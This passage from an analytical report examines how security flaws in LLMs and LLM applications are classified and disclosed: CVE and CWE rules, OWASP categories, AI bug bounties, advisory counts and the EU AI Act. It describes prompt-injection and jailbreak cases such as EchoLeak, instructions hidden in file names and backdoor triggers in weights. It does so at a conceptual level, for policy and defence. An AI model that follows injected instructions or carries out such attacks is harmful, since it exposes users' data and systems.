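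A mixed list therefore works well as a checklist for developers, but less well for the auditors and corporate buyers who, as Respan observes, also use OWASP's documents as a baseline. If a buyer asks a model's supplier whether its product "passes the LLM Top 10", the supplier cannot answer for permissions, document stores and output checks that the buyer will build later. OWASP could keep the single list and reduce this confusion by using the full title everywhere and stating who can fix each kind of flaw in an entry. This would be a small addition to the 2026 edition, which already has an appendix mapping every entry to nine other security frameworks and would need only one more column.

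## Whether a model can have a vulnerability of its own: the CVE debate

OWASP's ten entries are types of risk, while a CVE number identifies a specific flaw. An administrator who wants to know whether her company's copy of GitLab has a particular flaw usually looks for its CVE number. EchoLeak and the bug in PyTorch's loading code both have CVE numbers, but both are flaws in the software around a model. Security specialists disagree about whether flaws in a model's weights should get CVE numbers too.

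### What a number is for and who assigns it

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a name for one vulnerability, so researchers, vendors and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. Its public record lists at least one affected product. The number alone does not show how urgent the flaw is. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security stressed that the programme exists to solve a naming problem.

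Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers, and many of them are companies that number flaws in their own products. According to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, Anthropic became the 282nd CNA from the United States on 28 July 2026. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the CNA whose remit fits best, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root directs another CNA to number it.

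The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. One is an instance of a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (by reading, altering or blocking something). The other is a set of "conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". Not every CNA uses this wording. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which numbers flaws in software for the Erlang programming language, quotes a different definition as official, one that requires a weakness in "computational logic". One could argue that a file of weights doesn't meet that requirement because it contains only numbers. The programme's current definition is less open to that argument, because companies release models as products and those models have behaviours.

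Suppose someone finds a phrase that makes a downloaded model explain how to produce a nerve agent. Nobody's data leaks and no computer stops working, so the part of the definition about confidentiality, integrity and availability does not obviously apply. The part about policy applies if a developer's list of forbidden requests is a security policy, but the definition does not specify whether it is.

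Under another rule, CNAs should not treat getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation. Refusal training could well count as inherently imperfect. But a CNA may not refuse to assign a number solely because the product is AI, and it should assign one if it cannot reach a clear decision. A conscientious CNA could therefore decide the nerve-agent case either way, and much depends on what people think the numbers should achieve.

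### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts most proposals for model CVEs into three categories:

- **Application or framework vulnerabilities.** The bug is in the software that loads or serves the model, such as careless handling of user sessions. The number should go to that software.
- **Supply-chain issues.** Someone has tampered with the weights, the training data or the site that hosts them. NVIDIA thinks supply-chain security measures track these better than CVEs do.
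- **Statistical behaviours.** The model memorises training data, shows bias or gives wrong answers to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA regards these as properties of machine learning that developers have to handle in their applications.

NVIDIA then asks two questions about any remaining proposal. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the issue is unique to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. Anyone with unlimited access to a model can try to copy it or extract its training data, so a CVE number for one model would only describe a risk that all models share.

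The first CVE for a flaw caused by a machine-learning model supports NVIDIA's position. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes how the security company Proofpoint returned its model's exact output to anyone who queried it, so attackers needed far fewer queries to copy it. Proofpoint fixed the flaw by returning less information, a change to the service around the model.

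The question about intended function is hard to use because the answer depends on what "intended" means. NVIDIA writes that a jailbroken model "applies its parameters as trained", but every model does this with every input, so no model could fail by that standard. In the more ordinary sense of "intended", a copy of gpt-oss fails when it complies with requests that OpenAI trained it to refuse.

NVIDIA's question about uniqueness is stricter than the CVE rules. When several products contain the same vulnerable code, the rules require one shared CVE number, so a flaw can get a number without being unique to a product. NVIDIA's argument is stronger for flaws common to a whole technology. Cattell and Ghosh also observe that some design failures affect all models of a similar type and may have no solution with current methods.

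NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that an attacker has deliberately backdoored through poisoned training data. Such a file is "a discrete, trackable artifact", and customers can check whether they have it. The CVE Program's rules allow, but do not require, a CVE number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious. NVIDIA still thinks that checking where the data and weights came from is often the better remedy.

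The exception for backdoors depends on the attacker's intent, but intent makes little difference to the customer. Suppose ordinary training accidentally left a model with a phrase that reliably made it run a destructive command. A hospital using the model would need the same warning as if someone had planted the phrase. A backdoor is suitable for a CVE number because it is specific and repeatable, and an accidental flaw can be both.

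### How far a model resembles a database

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection. In blind SQL injection, a website does not display the data the attacker wants, but the attacker can work it out one bit at a time by sending crafted queries and observing how the site responds. The database answers every query correctly. The fault is in the application, which let the attacker's text become part of a query.

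This is a good comparison for attacks that rely on many queries to the model, like the one on Proofpoint, because the application can limit the queries and the detail of the answers. It is a poor comparison for prompt injection, because application developers can't fairly be blamed for omitting a safeguard that does not exist. A web developer can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, but David C argues that nothing comparable exists for a prompt. Cisco likewise notes that AI systems generally do not separate the control plane, which carries commands, from the data plane.

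However, the number does not necessarily belong to the model. The CVE rules cover products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If it cannot, one number covers all the products.

An application can use a model securely against data theft by denying it either private data or any route to the outside, as with the CV summariser. Microsoft could have closed the routes that EchoLeak used, so assigning the CVE to Copilot was correct. This supports NVIDIA's conclusion without relying on the database analogy.

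There may be no secure way to have a model summarize untrusted text, because any model that reads such text can be swayed into giving a misleading summary. Read literally, the rule would then require the same CVE number for every product in which a language model reads untrusted text. An administrator would find that number on nearly every AI product and learn nothing from it. A flaw that general is a weakness and belongs in a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

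### CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection

The catalogue's entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the entry with its related CVE records in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. A product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model confuse users' input with the developer's directives. This definition locates the error in how the product builds its prompts. But the entry also explains that models treat all instructions as legitimate and often have no way to recognise malicious ones, which is a limitation of the model.

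The entry lists six points at which the error can arise. The last column below is not part of the entry.

| Stage | How the error arises | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | The application gives the model trusted and untrusted text without distinguishing them | Application developer |
| Implementation | The application does not validate input before adding it to a prompt | Application developer |
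| Training | Training does not account for malicious input | Model developer |
| System configuration | Settings let someone manipulate the model's parameters | Whoever runs the application |
| Integration | A developer connects the model to other software | Application developer |
| Bundling | A developer packages the model with other software | Application developer |

Five of the six stages concern the application, which fits NVIDIA's view. The training stage does not fit it, because if poor training can introduce a weakness, the weights can contain an error even when the model computes exactly what it was trained to compute.

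CWE-1427 is a child of CWE-77, the general entry for command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command that a program runs. To "neutralise" input there means to remove or disable the characters that the program treats as special, such as a semicolon that separates two commands, and a programmer can list those characters. CWE-1427 accordingly recommends filtering out syntax that is specific to LLMs, such as markup tags, but an attacker doesn't need any, as the EchoLeak email showed. Classifying prompt injection under command injection gives a good idea of how bad the consequences can be, but it also suggests that a complete fix exists, and David C warned engineers not to expect one.

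The entry also covers less than its reputation suggests. Its note for analysts says that a different weakness might be the root cause if the main concern is a jailbreak, or a prompt built from third-party text that the product should not have trusted, as may happen in indirect prompt injection. On that reading, EchoLeak could fall outside the entry. CNAs also don't always apply the label carefully. In December 2026, IBM applied it to a flaw in its IBM i operating system that lets a user gain administrator privileges, although the flaw's description mentions no language model or prompt.

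### Numbers given to applications

CVE numbers can work well for flaws in applications, as CVE-2024-3303 shows. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue in GitLab Enterprise Edition, a platform for storing and managing code. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty, and GitLab, which is a CNA, assigned the CVE number. According to the record reproduced by CIRCL, the flaw affected versions from 16.0 until the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. GitLab scored its severity at 6.4 out of 10 because the attack was complex and required both an account and some action by a victim.

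An administrator can compare her version with this list and install the update. She does not need to know which model GitLab used, and the record does not name it. The record also does not explain what GitLab changed, so another company with a similar feature can learn little from it. GitLab reserved the number in April 2024 but did not publish the record until February 2025.

Other records do name a model. In 2025, the security company Tenable assigned a CVE number to a flaw that could make the coding assistant Windsurf follow instructions hidden in a file's name. The record lists Windsurf version 1.10.7 in "Write mode" with the SWE-1 model. Amazon's record of 25 November 2026 covers Kiro Web, an online service in which AI agents write code. Kiro Web mishandled some content that an agent repeated back to the user, and an attacker could exploit this to run commands in the user's development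 environment. Amazon says this could happen in combination with "specific models such as DeepSeek v3.2", GLM-5, Qwen3-coder-next and two versions of MiniMax.

Kiro's flaw therefore depended on both the application's code and the choice of model, and Amazon could fix it by changing the code. But the record lists only Kiro Web as an affected product and mentions the models only in the free-text description. A company that had built a different coding agent on Qwen3-coder-next would have had no reason to look up a flaw in Kiro.

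### The case for recording a model's flaws

That company's position is the best argument against NVIDIA's view. If only applications get CVE numbers, each vendor that builds on flawed weights has to discover the problem for itself, and an untested application will have no record. Many organisations also check their software against CVE records automatically. A hospital that runs downloaded weights could learn about a flaw in PyTorch this way, but not about a newly discovered backdoor trigger in the weights it loads.

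NVIDIA replies that CVE numbers for models add "noise without delivering actionable guidance". But customers can act on information about a model by switching to another one, restricting its tools, or installing a retrained version if the developer releases one. A developer can also withdraw a version it cannot repair. The CVE rules do not require a fix to exist before a CNA assigns a number. A buyer could use CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as easy to hijack as those built on US models.

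A CVE record describes a flaw that a version either has or lacks, so a rate, such as a ratio of 12, does not easily fit. Cattell and Ghosh point out that people expect models to make mistakes. One spam message in an inbox is no reason to report a spam filter, and even thousands of missed messages may call only for routine retraining. But a simple method that gets any message past the filter is worth reporting. Someone has to choose a threshold between these extremes.

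Counting the flaws would be difficult as well. CNAs are supposed to assign separate numbers to vulnerabilities that a developer can fix separately. If a developer trains a model to resist one jailbreak and a reworded version still works, it is unclear whether the model has one flaw or thousands. Participants in the CVE programme's July forum reported that AI tools had already increased the number of vulnerability reports they received, in some cases tenfold or more, and that many of these reports were duplicates or mistaken. Assigning a separate number to every successful jailbreak would soon add to the strain on the programme.

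Hosted models raise a further problem because a record of a flaw might be impossible to check a week later. Cattell and Ghosh note that users often cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a flaw once the company has changed the model. Downloaded weights do not have this problem, since they stay the same and any researcher can test them again.

Cattell and Ghosh propose a separate process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. A developer would state in a model card what the model is for and what it should not do. Researchers would report flaws against that statement, and an adjudication process would decide which reports are valid. The model card would provide the written statement of intent that NVIDIA's question about intended function lacks, but the process would also give developers an incentive to promise very little. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*,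 Cattell describes the proposal as the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning, and acknowledges that it is mostly untested. He and others tested parts of it at a public event where volunteers attacked a language model.

Records of AI flaws already exist outside the CVE list. The security company Zafran writes in *No CVE, No Problem* that the AI Vulnerability Database classifies failures of AI systems by the stage of development at which they arise. Zafran adds that defenders lose time when researchers describe the same poisoning method differently. 0DIN, a bug bounty for generative AI, lists individual models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and states which kinds of report it accepts for each, so identifying a flaw by model is practical. Rootshell's *Modernizing Vulnerability Sharing for AI Threats* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks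 proposed a centre where companies would share information about threats to AI.

The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors to disclose flaws together, has also published a vulnerability note on a flaw that received no CVE number. The company Skylight Cyber had found a way around Cylance's malware detector, which relied on machine learning. CERT's notes can list several vendors, so they suit a jailbreak that works on many companies' models.

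A sensible approach would give CVE numbers to specific, repeatable flaws in weights that people have downloaded, whether or not someone planted them. It would record general susceptibility to jailbreaks or injection elsewhere, as test results for each model version. Flaws in applications would keep their own CVE numbers, and their records would include a field listing the models involved, which other companies could search.

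### What the CVE Program has settled

The CVE programme leans towards NVIDIA's position. On 1 October 2025, its AI Working Group, formed in August 2024, showed the programme's board a draft "playbook" for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the minutes (CVE Board, 2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not in the models themselves. The draft covers prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, and is meant to clarify when a flaw should get a CVE number. Board members asked for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits.

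The word "most" allows exceptions, as do the current rules, which do not exclude models but contain no test written for them. The rules also require the programme to consider changing its guidance if a consensus develops about a "vulnerability-like" issue.

The programme's other recent work on AI mainly concerns AI that finds bugs in ordinary software. That was the subject of the July forum, which reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the programme. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial in which leading AI companies may assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other organisations' products, unless the product's supplier is itself a CNA. An AI company in the pilot therefore could not number a flaw in a rival's model if the rival was a CNA, even if everyone agreed that flaws in models qualify for CVE numbers.

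### What AI companies count as a security bug

A product's maker usually decides first whether a flaw gets a CVE number, so AI companies' policies matter as much as the definition. OpenAI (2025) assigns numbers to flaws that could compromise its systems, its data or the software it distributes. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, even though it calls them vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* similarly defines a universal jailbreak as "a vulnerability that consistently bypasses Claude's safety measures", but the company's main bug bounty excludes jailbreaks.

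A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic separate security bugs from unwanted model behaviour, but they differ on what counts as each.

| Company | Security or abuse reports | Reports about the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access to data or functions beyond a user's permissions goes to the Security Bug Bounty. Hijacking of a victim's agent goes to the Safety Bug Bounty | Jailbreaks go to separate safety channels and occasional private campaigns |
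| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak data go to the AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Jailbreaks and harmful or false answers go to the feedback function inside each product |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code go to the public bug bounty | Jailbreaks and harmful answers go to a dedicated email address. Universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats have their own bounty |

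Google judges a report mainly by the harm it demonstrates. In 2023 it accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, but rejected jailbreaks in a user's own session. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists theft of sensitive data and changes to a victim's account as eligible under the programme launched in October 2025. The highest payment, $20,000, is for account changes in Google's main products. The article also says that the programme excludes "prompt injections", which is misleading given the harms it lists as eligible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that interaction with a language model can be an integral part of an eligible flaw. An injection therefore appears to qualify when it harms someone else, but not when it only changes what the model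 says.

Google has a practical reason for directing reports of jailbreaks to its feedback function. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the function records the model's version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. A public record of model flaws would need the same information, but users' reports go only to Google.

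OpenAI treats agent hijacking as a safety matter. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts risks that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. These include third-party text that takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. A minimum success rate makes reports easier to verify, but this one is high. An attack that worked 10% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker could repeat it until it succeeded.

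The May 2026 version of Anthropic's public policy does not mention prompt injection by name. It treats bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt as vulnerabilities, so an injection that ran a command without the user's approval would probably count. Anthropic holds the user responsible if they have turned on automatic acceptance of edits and other software then runs a file that Claude Code has changed. It took the same position when LayerX reported the calendar attack on Claude Desktop.

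Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks, which must elicit detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions and get past the classifiers that screen conversations. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy is reasonable when the answers could help someone build a weapon, but other developers may never learn that a technique that worked on Claude could also work on their own models.

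Companies disagree even about flaws that are plainly in the application. Microsoft assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, and Amazon assigned one to the flaw in Kiro Web, although both companies fixed the flaws themselves and customers had nothing to install. OpenAI generally does not assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, so an identical theft through ChatGPT might leave no CVE record. Companies also set different thresholds for harm. In 2023, Google paid for the extraction of a system prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to a flaw in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, whose chat assistant could reveal its system prompt, although the record does not mention any secrets in the prompt.

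OpenAI's exclusions are not necessarily final. If a researcher has published a flaw and the company's written policy rules out a CVE number for it, the CVE rules require a Root to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. A researcher could use this procedure to seek a ruling on a jailbreak or a backdoor in a particular model. The Root would then have to decide whether a developer's list of forbidden requests is a security policy.

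## What published security advisories for LLM software record

CVE numbers identify flaws in products, and AI companies mostly direct jailbreak reports to separate channels. Public records of flaws in LLM software therefore mainly describe the code around the models. Counts of these records by several research teams can help a developer decide what to fix in an application, but they are easy to misread as evidence that models are seldom at fault.

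### The 295 GitHub advisories

GitHub keeps a public database of security advisories for packages, the reusable pieces of software that programmers build into their own programs. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "gpt", "claude", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories.

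A keyword can appear in an advisory that has little to do with LLMs, so the researchers also reviewed the 133 packages affected. They judged that 84 of the packages would lose their purpose without LLMs. These accounted for 226 advisories and include vLLM, which runs models, and LangChain, which connects models to other software. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools that LLM applications often use, such as the database Milvus. The other 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had no real connection to LLMs.

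The researchers drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 in the first two groups. Two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list. Before they resolved their differences, their agreement was 0.76 by Cohen's kappa and 0.95 by Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is probably lower here because it tends to fall when one answer is much more common than the other, and most categories do not apply to most advisories.

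Familiar coding errors were the most common problems in the full set of 295. Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, appeared 24 times. Command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data, as with pickle files) appeared 22 times each. The sample of 100 showed much the same pattern.

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness specific to LLMs. This result was likely because every label comes from the existing CWE catalogue. But the catalogue already has an entry for prompt injection, and that entry, CWE-1427, was not among the ten most common labels.

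The OWASP categories gave a different picture of the 100 advisories:

| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories | Coding error most often found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 | Operating-system command injection (9) |
| Excessive Agency | 20 | Command injection (8) |
| Prompt Injection | 18 | Command injection (5) |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 | None more than 3 times |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 | No limit on resources (5) |
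| Improper Output Handling | 12 | Command injection (4) |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 | Unsafe deserialization (4) |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 | None more than 3 times |
| System Prompt Leakage; Misinformation | 0 | None |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had more than one label. Seven were labeled with all three of Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency. In one of these, an attacker's prompt influenced the arguments that a model gave to a tool, and the software passed them unchecked to a function that ran commands.

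Supply Chain's lead is too large to be due to sampling chance, but much of it may come from the choice of database. Every package in the database could become part of someone else's product, so almost any flaw in one can be called a supply-chain risk. For example, six of the 44 advisories involved a missing login check, which is a simple mistake by the package's own programmers. The poisoning label is also broad. Four of its seven advisories involved unsafe deserialization, which is a flaw in the code that loads data rather than in the training data.

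### The spacy-llm advisory

spacy-llm is a package for using LLMs in spaCy, a library for processing text. GitHub's *Spacy-LLM Server-Side Template Injection (SSTI) vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let attackers run any code they liked by putting a crafted payload in the "template field". It gives the flaw a CVE number and two CWE labels, one for code injection and one for mishandling templates. It lists versions up to 0.7.2 as affected and 0.7.3 as fixed.

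A template here is a prompt with a slot to fill, such as "List the people named in this text" followed by a slot for the text. Jinja, the program that fills the slots, can also evaluate expressions written in the template, and some expressions can run commands on the computer. The coding error was running Jinja without a sandbox. Explosion, the package's developer, explains in *Releases* that an untrusted configuration file could exploit the flaw. Version 0.7.3 runs Jinja in a sandbox.

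Shifat and colleagues use the same advisory to illustrate risk that passes through a model, but in the attack that Explosion describes, the harmful code runs while Jinja is preparing the prompt, before the model has received anything. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not stop it. They also write that the attack works through prompt templates and "model-generated content", which the CWE label leaves out, and they are right that the label does not show how the attacker's text arrives.

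If an application lets a model write or edit templates, an attacker could exploit the flaw by planting text that leads the model to add a harmful expression, which Jinja would then run. The coding error and the repair would be the same, but the attack would work only if the model followed the planted text.

An attack on another package, Langroid, does need a model. The attacker gets one of Langroid's agents to write a malicious expression into a plan for searching data, and ordinary code then evaluates the expression (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*). This flaw and the one in spacy-llm are both labelled code injection, so the label alone doesn't show which attack needs a model.

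GitHub's advisories have no field for whether an attack needs a model to act. If they had a simple one with the values "always", "sometimes" and "never", developers could see whether changing models might affect their risk.

### Counts from the CVE list

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. One part of the system proposed a classification and another criticised it. The system classed roughly 2,000 records (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of the total) were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain. The rest (0.52%) were "adversarial AI", which the system sorted further using NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

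If the system had wrongly labelled even 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial AI, it would have added about 630 false cases, almost as many as the total it found in that category.

The total also depends on what counts as AI. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 5,513 AI-related CVEs for the same five years in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro. That was about 3.3% of all CVEs in their database. They included flaws in drivers for graphics chips, and over half of the AI-related CVEs in their full dataset, which starts in 2018, concern such hardware and its software. These flaws can matter to a company that runs its own models, but they are not evidence of how an LLM application handles an email from a stranger.

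Ma and colleagues asked more narrowly whether an attack requires an LLM to act. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components listed by huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Five researchers read the descriptions, sample attacks and patches, and judged 2,772 of the vulnerabilities to be unrelated to LLMs. Another 75 were in LLM software but could be exploited without a model, and only 41 required one. In an earlier dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities from the LLM supply chain, 11 required a model.

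### The 312,868 developer discussions

Developers often discuss security problems in public without filing an advisory. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to models there. Only about 1% contained an obvious security keyword, so the researchers labelled 723 posts by hand and trained a small language model on them to recognise security discussions. Using this model, they identified 312,868 security discussions, of which only 320, or about one in 1,000, were linked to a CVE number.

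This does not mean that more than 300,000 vulnerabilities went unrecorded. In a sample the researchers checked, 13.3% of the classifier's choices were not about security. Their definition of security also included accidental failures as well as attacks. The most common type of problem was software incompatibility, such as a crash caused by an unrecognised file type, which would seldom warrant a CVE number.

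Several discussions can also concern the same incident. After attackers slipped a cryptocurrency miner into the Ultralytics package, people opened separate threads in the projects that used it. The ratio of discussions to CVE numbers therefore overstates how many records are missing, though some real problems certainly have no record.

The researchers then read 753 genuine security posts and coded the problems and solutions in each. Some posts had several codes.

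| Theme | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Problems with models made up 11% of the total. One post concerned a prompt format for an NVIDIA model that marked the user's turn with ordinary text instead of a special token, so an attacker could imitate the marker. About half the sampled posts came from Hugging Face, although it supplied less than 3% of the security discussions in the whole collection. Because Hugging Face is mainly a site for sharing models, model problems may make up less than 11% of the whole collection.

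Developers proposed few solutions for model problems, mostly prompt changes or output filters. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers treat models as black boxes and work around their flaws.

### Why the counts cannot show how common model flaws are

The share of records that involve a model's behaviour varies enormously between these studies:

| Study | Records counted | Share involving the model's behaviour |
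|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 advisories for LLM-related packages | 18% prompt injection |
| Maugeri | About 128,000 CVEs of all kinds | 0.52% adversarial AI |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 vulnerabilities in AI components | 1.4% need an LLM to act |
| Ma and colleagues | The 116 of these related to LLMs | 35% need an LLM to act |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 1,525 problems in 753 posts | 11% concern the model |

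These percentages do not estimate how often models are at fault in practice, because an entry in GitHub's database needs a package name and a range of versions. A phrase that jailbreaks Claude has neither, so the database would not list it even if it worked every time. The database would also omit EchoLeak, because Copilot is not a package, and the Pacman leak, because the connector's code had no error.

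A database that records a smaller fraction of model flaws than of application flaws will understate the models' share of the total. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws in applications and 10,000 in models, and that a database records half of the application flaws but only 1% of the model flaws. It will contain 500 application flaws and 100 model flaws. Models will account for 17% of the recorded flaws, although they account for 91% of all flaws. If the database accepts no model flaws, their recorded share will be zero however many exist.

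Shifat and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that Misinformation and System Prompt Leakage may be absent from their sample because of what people report, and that they could study only disclosed flaws. Their statement that the main risks come from interactions between components "more often than from model internals alone" is therefore true of the advisories but cannot be extended to LLM risks in general.

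Counts also depend on where people look. AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's audit of one machine-learning library, TensorFlow. AI tools are now changing the counts too. According to *SoK* (2026), the number of CVE records crediting an LLM-based system with finding the flaw grew 8.8-fold per year between July 2025 and September 2026. More than half of that period came after the last of the 295 GitHub advisories.

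Search terms can also distort the results. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found 108 valid CVE records that mentioned "MCP" or the protocol's full name. In 72, the letters stood for something else, such as a type of chip packaging. After further checks, 24 records remained for January 2025 to February 2026. Girnus and colleagues counted 95 for MCP servers in 2025 alone. A claim that MCP flaws are growing quickly could depend heavily on the counting method used for each year.

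### What the records establish about applications

The studies give good evidence that LLM applications contain ordinary coding errors, many of them serious. About two-thirds of the 295 GitHub advisories were rated high or critical in severity. None of the studies shows that LLM software has more flaws than other software of similar size, because they count reported flaws but don't measure how much code people examined.

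Ordinary errors are also comparatively easy to repair. About four in five of the GitHub advisories already listed a fix when the researchers collected them. A developer can remove the flaw by installing the new version of the affected package, without waiting for a better model. A team that tested only for prompt injection would miss many of these flaws.

The 41 vulnerabilities that needed an LLM show where applications trust a model too much. In 20 of them, the application ran code or an expression that the model had written. In seven, it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven, it let the model choose a tool or fill in the arguments for a privileged action. In the remaining seven, it displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. Just over half of the 41 were critical, a larger share than among the vulnerabilities that did not need a model.

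Treating a model's output as untrusted input protects against both direct attacks and prompt injection. Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, used to pass some arguments straight to Git's command line. He and colleagues explain that an attacker who controlled the program connected to the server could exploit this directly, while an outsider could use prompt injection to make a model supply the harmful argument. Anthropic fixed the flaw in December 2025 by cleaning the arguments before they reached Git, whether an attacker or a misled model had written them.

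## Models and systems in the EU AI Act and in NIST and ETSI guidance

Laws and standards assign the work of preventing security flaws, so they have to specify which company is responsible for which part of a product. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that people build with them. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, separates the two in some documents and merges them in others. ETSI, a European standards body, covers both in a single standard. In all these texts, "system" usually means an application together with its model.

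### Two definitions in the AI Act

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can do many different tasks competently, and can become part of many kinds of application. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fit this definition.

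Taken alone, the first definition could also cover a model, because a model running on a computer infers outputs from its input. The Act separates the two in a recital, an introductory passage that courts use to interpret a law but that creates no duties itself. According to *Recital 97*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and become systems only with further components, "such as for example a user interface". The stated reason for the distinction is legal certainty.

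The interface test is easy for a lawyer to apply but reveals little about security. Adding either a plain chat window or a connected mailbox turns a model into a system, though the mailbox gives an attacker much more to exploit. The European Commission uses the same test for agents. It explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is a system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission says it cannot be more precise than "typically" because the law does not define agents.

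The Act's line between models and systems also differs from the line between the weights and the software around them. The recital lists programming interfaces (APIs) among the ways of putting a *model* on the market, but an API customer receives the weights' output only after it has passed through the developer's servers, with whatever filters and logs the developer has added. DeepSeek's hosted interface would therefore count as a way of supplying a model, although its open database of users' chats had nothing to do with the weights.

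Elsewhere the Act distinguishes less carefully between models and systems. It defines training data as data for "training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters", but those parameters are the model's weights. Amendments passed in 2026 refer to a "type and model of AI system", where "model" has its commercial sense, as in a model of car. These phrases are unlikely to mislead a lawyer, but they could confuse an engineer searching the text for duties concerning models.

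Under the recital, a company that puts its own model into its own product must follow the rules for models as well as those for systems. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that the model and the system can also have different providers, with obligations at both levels.

### Article 15 and Article 55

The Act's strictest rules for applications concern high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some that are safety components of products such as medical devices. Under *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk system must withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its provider must take measures against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make "the AI model" err, attacks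 on confidentiality, and "model flaws".

The duty falls on the system's provider, but most of the list concerns the model. That makes sense, because people encounter a flaw in the weights only through an application. But a company that rents its model cannot inspect the data the model's developer used, so it has to rely on the words "where appropriate" and on whatever the developer discloses.

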